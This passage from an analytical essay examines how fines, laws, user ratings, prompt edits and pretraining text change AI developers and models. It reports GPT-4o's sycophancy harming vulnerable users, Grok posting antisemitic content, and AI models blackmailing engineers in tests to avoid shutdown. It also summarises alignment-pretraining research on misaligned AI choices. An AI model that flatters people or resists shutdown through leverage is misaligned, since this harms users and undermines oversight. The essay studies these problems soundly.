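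Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. Developers who release a model openly cannot monitor how people use it or take it back, and they often earn little from it. Liability for every later misuse could easily exceed anything they gain. Whether this is a reason to oppose strict liability depends on one's view of open-source models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that powerful ones will bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", though his company competes with them.

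The remaining drawback of strict liability is that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer liable for whatever a hospital or bank does with its model would rather run the service itself. Supporters want developers to be liable for how customers use their models, since large developers have tended to stay silent when their models failed in other companies' products, and strict liability would make it expensive to do so.

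The example leaves out the strongest economic objection to strict liability because it treats the developer's 2.5 as the whole value of the product. If users gain another 10 that the developer can't charge for, society loses when strict liability keeps the product off the market. The rule is therefore easier to justify for a system that mainly endangers strangers than for one that benefits far more people than pay for it. Australia's proposed offence avoids part of this objection by keeping a "reasonable steps" test, which makes it closer to negligence.

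### Developers that had no incident

In the simple update rule, a developer changes only after it receives a reward itself. A new law also affects developers that have never had an incident, and many of them adjust before anyone has penalised them. In July 2024 Meta said it would keep a forthcoming model that handles images as well as text out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. No regulator had fined it for such a model. American mine owners improved safety once the law required them to report their safety records to investors. A learner that reacts only to past rewards would not have changed in either case, so Meta and the mine owners must have used something like foresight.

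A law can spread the lesson to other developers after one developer's incident. If ten developers each learn only from their own penalties, ten groups of people have to suffer before all of them are careful. A law can also respond to harm in other countries. Birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide, mostly in Europe, led Congress to tighten American drug law in 1962, although an American regulator had kept the drug off the US market.

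The same reach makes mistakes more harmful. When a parliament draws the wrong conclusion from an incident, it imposes the error on the whole industry rather than on one developer, and fewer companies are left doing something different that could reveal the mistake. Companies also influence what governments conclude, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has no such influence over its reward function. For example, PM&C recommends exchanging staff with AI developers, on the sensible ground that they know most about their own models.

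A law can also outlast the memory of the scandal. In the first worked example, a penalty made a developer cautious, but the developer returned to its old habits after two profitable releases. If the penalty is written into law, it still applies to the next release, however well the last two went. But it is enforced only while a regulator has the staff to look for violations, and paying for that staff is preparedness spending, for which American voters did not reward their presidents.

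## How reactions reach the model itself

Fines, lawsuits and new laws act on the people who run a company. A scandal changes how the company's chatbot answers only if it leads to a change in the model's parameters, the text the model receives or the software around it. This can happen in four ways.

| Route | What goes in | What changes | How fast | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
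| User ratings | Clicks that approve or disapprove of an answer | The model's parameters | Weeks or months, with the next update | Yes |
| Edits by the developer | A decision by the developer's staff | Instructions, filters or, after retraining, parameters | Hours for instructions, much longer for retraining | No, unless staff choose to retrain with rewards |
| News read during use | Web pages and posts that a search returns | Only the text in front of the model | As soon as a search can find the page | No |
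| Coverage in pretraining | Articles, fiction and research about AI | The parameters of a later model | Months or years | No, it is imitation |

In the update rule's notation, ratings and pretraining change the parameters θ, and therefore the policy. A new instruction or search result changes only the situation s, so the model answers differently with the same policy.

### User ratings as reward

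In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a scandal affects hired workers' ratings only if the developer rewrites their guidelines or asks them to judge new kinds of answers. ChatGPT users can also rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on those clicks.

OpenAI published two accounts of what followed, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, later the same week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's staff decide how much each signal counts.

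The update went out on 24 and 25 April to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it favoured pleasing users over being honest. GPT-4o flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. To make fun of this, one user proposed opening a cafe that serves soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the plan "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

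OpenAI's diagnosis was that the new signal and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

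frank: (1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8w

flattering: (1 − w) × 0.4 + w × 0.9 = 0.4 + 0.5w

With a weight of 0.2 on the clicks, the frank answer scores 0.84 and the flattering one 0.50. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.52, and each update makes flattery more likely. The main signal still penalizes flattery as much as before, but when the weight on the clicks is above about 0.46, that penalty is too small to keep the frank answer ahead.

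OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The clicks probably contributed to the fault, but OpenAI gave no results for a model trained without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

Before the release, nearly everything OpenAI measured about users' reactions was favourable. The company had tested several candidates on small groups of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and chose HH based on the user data.

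Public complaints started right away. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thanked the people who had spoken up.

So users' clicks helped to cause the fault, and their complaints got it corrected. A click rates a single answer as the user reads it, and one compliment can be pleasant. The complaints identified the fault because they described a pattern that people had noticed over many answers and by comparing screenshots. But the complaints were never used as a reward in training. Managers read them and restored the old parameters, which discarded everything the model had learned from the update, including any improvements.

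Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back only as far as GG, a version from late March, because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic. The outcry led OpenAI to remove the most conspicuous flattery, but much of the rest remained.

User ratings were also a poor way to detect the worst harm, because someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe is likely to click thumbs-up. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, which turned out to be an early sign of trouble. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

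### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But many users hated GPT-5. They called it cold, said they had lost a friend, and campaigned on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers.

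*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of that campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users who didn't post.

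Some of these users were defending behaviour that others considered dangerous. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. If that is right, the reward depends on the model, because it comes from people the model has already influenced.

The warning doesn't apply equally to everyone who protested. A novelist who found GPT-4o the better collaborator was not asking for flattery, and adults may reasonably value a companion that would worry a psychiatrist. There was some evidence of harm, though. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely or distressed people use it more.

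The protest affected later models as well as which models users could choose. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it wrote that the feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust the chatbot's warmth. OpenAI did not explain how, so the change could have been reinforcement learning, if staff turned the complaints into ratings and trained on them, or an edit, if they wrote new style settings.

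Commercial pressure worked in the same direction. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared an internal "Code Orange" alert and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman had announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax some restrictions.

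A second wave of protest failed to reverse OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which came with about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts made under the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by the time it was retired. Fortune (2026) put this at roughly 100,000 people, some of whom objected to guardrails in newer models that discouraged the relationships they had formed. The campaign had lasted, but far fewer customers were at stake, and OpenAI believed that its newer models now offered what the protesters had missed.

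### Edits after an outcry

The fastest way to change a chatbot is to rewrite its system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. OpenAI started with this on the Sunday after the GPT-4o update. A developer can also install a filter that blocks certain requests or answers. In September 2025, Wu notes, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. The switching protected some users without changing GPT-4o, and the #keep4o campaign objected to it too.

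In these cases, somebody at the company reads the complaints, decides what went wrong and specifies the remedy, and the model receives no reward. This is quicker than reinforcement learning and can be much more exact, since an instruction such as "do not flatter the user" contains information that a thousand thumbs-down clicks do not. But the remedy depends on that person diagnosing the problem correctly. An instruction also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the old behaviour can return when somebody deletes the instruction.

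Retraining changes the model's parameters. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. The public's anger prompts such training but is not used as the reward. Staff choose any rewards the training uses.

A few lines of instruction can greatly change what a model says, as Grok shows. Musk had complained about some of Grok's answers, and in early July 2025 xAI told it to assume that some information from the media was biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), the instructions that xAI published over the 4 July weekend also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

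xAI's own explanation was an accident. In the apology covered in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that a code update on the night of 7 July had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. As The Decoder describes them, they made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI took the chatbot offline, deleted the instructions and rewrote the system around them.

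The company may be right that nobody meant to restore those lines. But it had published a similar instruction only days earlier, so calling them "outdated" is generous. The episode began, at least in part, with an edit made in response to one man's displeasure and ended with another made in response to wider displeasure, and Grok did not learn from a reward in either case.

### News that the model reads during a conversation

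A week later, xAI had to explain why its newest model, Grok 4, was giving its surname as "MechaHitler". In a statement of 15 July, which Willison (2025) reprints, the company said that Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet. It found a viral meme about Grok having called itself MechaHitler and repeated the name. xAI found a related fault when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion. The model searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that.

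In the surname case, the public reaction to one incident became source material for the next. Many people presumably shared the meme to mock or condemn Grok, but the search returned it because it was relevant to the question. More condemnation would have produced more pages for the search to find, and each new screenshot of the answer could also have become a search result.

Through this route, a page can influence an answer as soon as a search engine indexes it, but the direct influence ends with the conversation. The next user gets the same answer only if the model runs a similar search. The process involves no reward or training, so the model learns nothing lasting, although to an outside observer Grok may seem to have adopted the name.

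xAI dealt with the problem by editing the system prompt again. One new instruction said that for questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". Another told the model to reason independently of stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The rule about outside sources stops memes from defining the chatbot, but it is a blunt rule, because it covers accurate reporting too. If a user asks Grok whether it has produced illegal images, a careful newspaper investigation is a third-party source about its behaviour.

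The account comes from xAI, which had an interest in blaming the internet so soon after blaming old code. It is still believable because the fault appeared when the model was asked a question it could not answer from its own instructions, and the fix addressed that kind of question.

### Coverage absorbed in pretraining

Articles about an incident can also affect models that do not exist yet. Developers pretrain a language model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, by having it predict each next word and adjusting it to make the correct word more probable. The adjustment is

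Δθ = α × ∇ log p(next word | preceding words)

This is the policy-gradient rule with 1 in place of r − b, so training makes every word in the text more likely, whatever the writer thought of the act described.

Training a model on the sentence "The assistant secretly copied itself to another server, which was a disgraceful breach of trust" makes "secretly copied itself" more probable after "The assistant". It also makes "disgraceful" more probable after a description of the copying. The model can therefore learn both that people condemn the act and that AI assistants do it. If a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may continue the text the way it has learned such stories go.

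In the first worked example, a penalty cut the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.22. With the same learning rate of 0.5, imitating one description of the action moves θ by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.25 and raises the probability to 0.56. A harsher article has the same effect, because the harshness is just more text to predict. (A real model moves far less after one sentence.)

The best test so far is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models that differed in what they had read about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One read ordinary web text. Another read the same text after a blocklist had removed about 9% of it, including most discussion of AI and fiction about hostile machines. Two more read the ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The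 AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

Tice and colleagues measured the effect with 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers intended. In one question, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. Articles on AI safety were the source for 2,671 of the questions, and the artificial documents described situations like the ones in these questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the documents also affected the AI's choices in situations they didn't cover.

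The researchers then trained every model on the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by the same 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried adding the artificial documents only at the end of the original training. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
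|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra text on misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra text on well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Extra text on misaligned AI, last 1% of training | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Extra text on well-behaved AI, last 1% of training | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The difference between the top two rows is the most relevant to real public reaction because it comes from text that people wrote. Including web text about AI in the training data raised the rate of misaligned choices from 31% to 45% on the article questions and from 22% to 40% on the textbook ones. But the blocklist removed news, fiction and research together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of news about incidents from the effect of fiction about dangerous AI.

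Extra documents about misaligned AI had a weak effect when the model read them throughout its initial training. Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the article questions and did not rise on the textbook questions. After the later training, that model chose the misaligned action less often than the one that had read only ordinary text (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to train out, perhaps because the model has learned to recognise it. When the model read the same kind of document at the end of its initial training, misaligned choices rose much more, and part of the increase remained after the later training, when the rate was 46%.

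Text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, cutting misaligned choices to 9%, and the later training raised them only to 13%. Many of these documents described an AI that considered the harmful action, rejected it and explained why. General stories with kind AI characters, tested separately, worked much less well. Adding good examples also worked better than deleting bad ones, so the finding gives journalists little reason to report fewer incidents. A developer worried about the coverage can add text about well-behaved AI to the training data. But the press won't supply that text unprompted, because good behavior by an AI isn't newsworthy.

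These were small models answering two-option questions, with one training run for each mixture of text. Their later training included no reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily, so it is uncertain how much of the effect would survive in a commercial model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. After 5,000 examples of unrelated later training, this advantage had disappeared. Tice and colleagues used millions of documents, which may be why their effect lasted longer.

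Anthropic thinks something similar happened to its own model, Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 2025 tests, in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now attributes this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, 2026). This explanation is consistent with the experiments, though they don't prove it for Claude. The widely read stories about the blackmail tests are now on the internet too, and the next models may be trained on them.

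### A proposal to train on institutional outcomes

None of these routes turns a fine or a court's judgment into a training signal. A proposal in *Institutional AI* (2026) would do something close to that, inside a simulation. It goes by the name of reinforcement learning through institutional feedback. Designers would first write rules for a population of AI agents, with a way to monitor them, a procedure for judging violations, and a schedule of sanctions. A sanction S reduces what an agent gains from an action a:

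gain after sanction = u(a) − S(a)

If the sanction for every violation exceeds what an agent could gain from it, each agent does best by obeying the rules. The designers would let the agents interact many times, record their behavior once they consistently comply, and train a new model to imitate it.

That last step is imitation, despite the name. The sanctions influence the agents who make the recordings, and the new model only copies what those agents did. The conduct it copies would at least be compliant, whereas the news a model reads is mostly about conduct that went wrong.

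For now, this is a proposal for what developers might do. A companion experiment tested monitoring and sanctions against price collusion among AI agents in simulated markets, but it did not train a new model on the results. Osmond (2026), in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, restates the proposal in an analysis of financial regulation but does not test it. The method also depends on monitors that catch violations. If they miss harmful but profitable behavior, the agents will continue it, and the recordings used to train the new model will include it as an example to follow.

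## Delayed, rare and irreversible harm

A language model in training may receive a score for each of a million answers, seconds after writing it. Developers and governments learn from far fewer outcomes, and some of these arrive years after the decisions behind them. By then it may be impossible to tell which decision caused the harm. If a harm is rare, carelessness looks profitable until the harm occurs. A few harms could be so large that nobody would survive to learn from them.

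### Many hands and the school in Minab

Credit assignment, or working out which actions led to an outcome, is hard even for a computer program with a perfect memory. When a chess program loses after forty moves, the result doesn't show which move was to blame. The simplest remedy is to give every move in the game the same final reward. This makes the good moves in a lost game less likely along with the blunder, but over thousands of games good moves become more likely because they turn up more often in wins. However, programs learn less well when rewards are sparse and the time horizon is long, as Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) note in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, a paper on teaching social norms to robots.

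A refinement called an eligibility trace gives recent decisions more of the credit. If the weight is multiplied by 0.8 for each year between the decision and the outcome, a decision made seven years earlier gets 0.8^7, or 21%, of the weight of one made on the day of the outcome. This works if recent decisions usually matter most, but it misleads the learner when the important mistake is an old one.

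On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. US databases listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. American forces had entered the site, along with other candidate targets, into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

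Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what some of them told Bloomberg, and *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen) reports what others told CNN. Together, the two articles describe at least five points at which someone could have saved the school.

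| When | What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| From about 2017 | Walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base, but the databases still listed a military site | The agencies that maintained the databases |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database | Whoever ran the two systems |
| Recent years | The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, shrank from ten people to one | The Pentagon's leaders |
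| Before the strike | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that the information on targets was badly out of date | The commanders |
| Before the strike | Some users expected Maven to point out stale records | The users, and perhaps Palantir |

If repairing any one of these faults would have prevented the strike, each person involved can truthfully say that it would not have happened without somebody else's mistake. Learning from the strike doesn't require dividing the blame among them, as a court or a newspaper might want to do. When a policy depends on many adjustable numbers, the update rule changes each one according to its own effect on the outcome, and these effects do not have to add up to 100%. Similarly, the Pentagon could repair all five faults without ranking them.

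An eligibility trace would do worse here, because it would put most of the weight on the commanders and on Maven's users, and only about a fifth as much on whoever left the analyst's 2019 note in the wrong system. Public discussion has a similar bias towards the last step, particularly when that step involves AI.

Palantir's response to the strike suggests that a developer can change its product without accepting blame for the old version. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software had failed. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for the data. But Torpey reports that after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some errors already.

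In March, weeks after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives the software long-term status and is meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The Pentagon had probably prepared that decision before the war, but a learner whose only reward was contracts would still have had no reason to change. The same commentary criticizes the lack of any rule requiring the Pentagon to pause, or to order an independent audit, after grave harm to civilians.

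The government has also made its own credit assignment harder. The military assesses the damage from a strike in three stages, and in the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage by early July. A separate investigation had interviewed service members, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see what they had said, while other commanders kept choosing targets in Iran.

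One official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that its report, submitted in April, needed more work because the failures went back years and involved many layers. That is plausible, since such failures are hard to untangle. Other sources said the Pentagon was limiting the damage to itself. A year earlier, an in-depth assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the general in charge of the agency that wrote it later lost his job. If officials saw his dismissal as a punishment for the finding, they had learned that finding out what went wrong is risky.

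O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not published its findings on 26 November. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies less in whether a human or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, he said, a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse.

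In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target. Their finding assigns responsibility to a state but does not identify which of the five faults mattered most. It may be enough for a penalty, but an engineer trying to prevent another such strike would need the unpublished report.

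### Blame as a clue

The public usually has much less information than the UN investigators, and often blames the AI itself. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that this blame is still useful. They agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but they think people's complaints about it contain evidence of what failed, and that companies waste this evidence by treating blame as a public-relations problem.

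Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of complaint. Some people say they don't understand how the system reached its result, which suggests its makers explained too little. Others say the system overruled them or left them no way to intervene, which suggests somebody gave it too much authority. Still others condemn the result as something no system should ever produce. Killoran and Park say this last complaint calls for a change in the rules that govern the system as well as a technical repair.

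The main example is a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. The families of patients who died allege that its algorithm, nH Predict, denied necessary care, that the company knew of a 90% error rate, and that it counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth says the program only guided its staff and people made every decision. If the appeal figure is right, then of 1,000 patients wrongly refused care, fewer than ten would have caused the company trouble by appealing. Most of the evidence would be in the complaints of the rest, if anyone collected them.

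In reinforcement learning terms, Killoran and Park propose using what people say in a reaction, as well as the reaction's size. A complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests where to look for the fault, as users' descriptions of GPT-4o's flattery did. But their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether the kind of complaint predicts the kind of fault. A system that works properly may still confuse people. In the Minab case, people outside the military knew too little to complain about anything more specific than AI.

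Killoran and Park also recognise the danger of scapegoating. If an institution can say that the algorithm decided, no person has to answer for the harm "and nothing changes". The officials who told Bloomberg about excessive trust in Maven may well have been right, but emphasising that fault was also convenient for them because it moved some of the attention to a contractor's product.

### Why rare harm teaches haste

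Even a developer that always identifies the right cause can learn the wrong lesson if the harm is rare. Suppose that each hasty release earns it 1, and that one in 200 leads to an incident that costs it 300. The expected value of a hasty release is then

1 − 300 / 200 = −0.5

and the developer would do better to take more care, if careful releases earn nothing extra but cause no incidents. It cannot see these odds, though. It sees only its own record, and the chance of making 20 hasty releases without an incident is

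0.995^20 ≈ 0.90

Nine in ten such developers would receive a reward of 20 from haste and have no incident. A developer would have to make 139 hasty releases before an incident became more likely than not.

The update rule makes this problem worse until an incident occurs. Suppose a developer chooses haste half the time, expects a reward of 0, and has a learning rate of 0.5. Twenty consecutive clean releases raise its probability of haste to about 0.90. If the next release causes the incident, the probability falls to about four in a million. Averaged over all developers, the rule favors caution, because the few that have an incident change so much. But at any given time most developers are becoming more careless, and their own experience seems to justify it.

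A clean record can be weak evidence of safety, as NASA's space shuttle shows. The shuttle had completed 24 missions when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the engineers were right, the chance of completing 24 flights safely was still 79%, so those flights were hardly any evidence for the managers' estimate. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

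People in laboratory experiments make a similar mistake. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average. It was chosen by 64% of the students who were told the odds, but by only 28% of those who had to learn the odds by sampling the two options. Most of the samplers drew only a few times, and many saw the large loss less often than its 10% chance would suggest, or never saw it.

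This argument applies only to harms that are rare for the developer. A chatbot fault that appears in one conversation in a million will appear about a thousand times in a billion conversations, which is enough to learn from if someone reports them. The danger comes from harms that few releases cause, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Delay has a similar effect even when the developer knows the odds. Suppose that the loss of 300 comes five years after the release, and that the developer discounts the future by a factor of 0.8 a year. Haste then appears to be worth

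1 − (300 × 0.8^5) / 200 ≈ +0.51

although its value was −0.5 without the discount. The factor of 0.8 is severe, but a mild one would be enough. Haste looks profitable to any company that counts next year's money at less than about 92% of this year's, which corresponds to demanding a return of a little over 8%. Many ordinary companies demand more than that from their investments.

The delay also lets unsafe products accumulate. With a five-year delay, a developer that makes four hasty releases a year will have made 20 more by the time the first loss can reach it. By then it will also have changed so much else that it may be unable to connect the loss with the release.

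March and Levinthal (1993), in *The myopia of learning*, argue that organisations that learn from experience tend to neglect the distant future and underestimate their chance of failure, even when they are not unusually greedy or stupid. They underestimate failure because they repeat what has worked, so their successes accumulate and make failure seem less likely than it is.

### The hot stove effect

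A learner can also be too cautious. Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove-lid and afterwards refuses to sit even on a cold one. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the hot stove effect after this cat. A learner that stops trying an option after a bad result gets no more evidence about it, so if it has judged the option too harshly, the mistake lasts. It discovers when it has judged an option too favourably, because it tries that option again.

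Imagine a new kind of AI product that gains its developer 1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 5 in the tenth. On average it gains 0.4, so it is worth selling. Now suppose that each developer gives up as soon as its total result falls below zero. One incident in the first five attempts is enough to cause that, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

About four in ten developers abandon the product within five attempts. Others quit after later incidents, and in the long run about 56% give up a product that was worth selling. Because they never try it again, they never discover their mistake. They look timid by nature. Denrell and March proposed that this learning process could explain such behaviour without a dislike of risk or an unwillingness to change.

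*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even when learners try a disappointing option less often instead of giving it up altogether. It also affects learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, most of whom end up underestimating an option's value. The bias therefore comes from the sample that the learner collects, and reasoning better about that sample is not enough to remove it.

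General Motors may have given up on robotaxis too early after one bad accident. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of one of its Cruise robotaxis, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, kept operating and later reported that in 56.7 million miles of driving its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

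We can't know whether General Motors made a mistake. The company also cited the cost of the business and the competition, and Cruise's cars may have been worse than Waymo's. But Cruise stopped driving before it had collected enough data to settle the question.

A developer can protect itself by reacting more slowly. If each developer in the example judged the product only once, after ten results, only 26% would abandon it. However, ten attempts cause one incident on average, and other people suffer part of the harm. Waiting is also unlikely to reveal the rarer danger in the earlier example, because a developer will probably still have seen no incident after 20 results. In both examples the developer has too little evidence, so changing how strongly it reacts to that evidence has limited benefit.

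### Near misses and shared records

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) ask how organisations can learn from events that almost never happen. They suggest studying each event in detail and from several points of view, and treating events that nearly happened as data too.

Near misses can greatly raise the chance that a developer sees a warning sign. If there are ten near misses for every incident (an invented ratio), a hasty release has a 5% chance of causing a near miss and a 0.5% chance of causing an incident. Over 20 such releases, the developer has a 64% chance of seeing at least one near miss, but only a 10% chance of seeing an incident.

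The simple update rule would ignore this evidence. A near miss does the developer no harm, so the reward is +1, the same as for a trouble-free release, and the developer becomes more likely to rush. March, Sproull and Tamuz point out that a near miss is ambiguous: when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, one person concludes that the sky is dangerous and another that pilots are good at avoiding collisions.

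Many people treat a near miss more like a success than a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley had people judge the manager of a space mission that escaped disaster only by luck. Participants rated this manager much closer to one whose mission succeeded than to one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

NASA had already made this error with the space shuttle. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off during the launch of *Atlantis* and hit one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying shuttles while it investigated. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam struck the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return, killing the crew of seven. Investigators found that foam had come off in more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and each safe landing had made the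 foam loss look more like a maintenance problem.

AI has also begun to cause near misses. Torpey mentions an American special operations analyst who got a false report from a chatbot that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts of nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. The military could count this as a success, because someone presumably found the mistake in time, or as proof that an answer invented by a chatbot can bring US forces close to a confrontation with China.

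Shared records help in a different way, by giving every developer the experience of all the others. If ten developers each make 20 hasty releases, the chance that at least one of the 200 leads to an incident is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

against 10% for a single developer. With near misses included, the group would almost certainly have something to study. American aviation works like this, and protects the people who report their own mistakes. A shared record is only as good as the reports in it, though, and each developer has to believe that another's accident could have been its own. A company that puts the accident down to a rival's incompetence will learn nothing from it.

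### Learning from failed launches

Organisations do learn from failure when conditions are good. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used the world's orbital rocket launches from 1957 to 2004 to examine how a launch's chance of failure depended on the number of earlier successes and failures by the same organisation. Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

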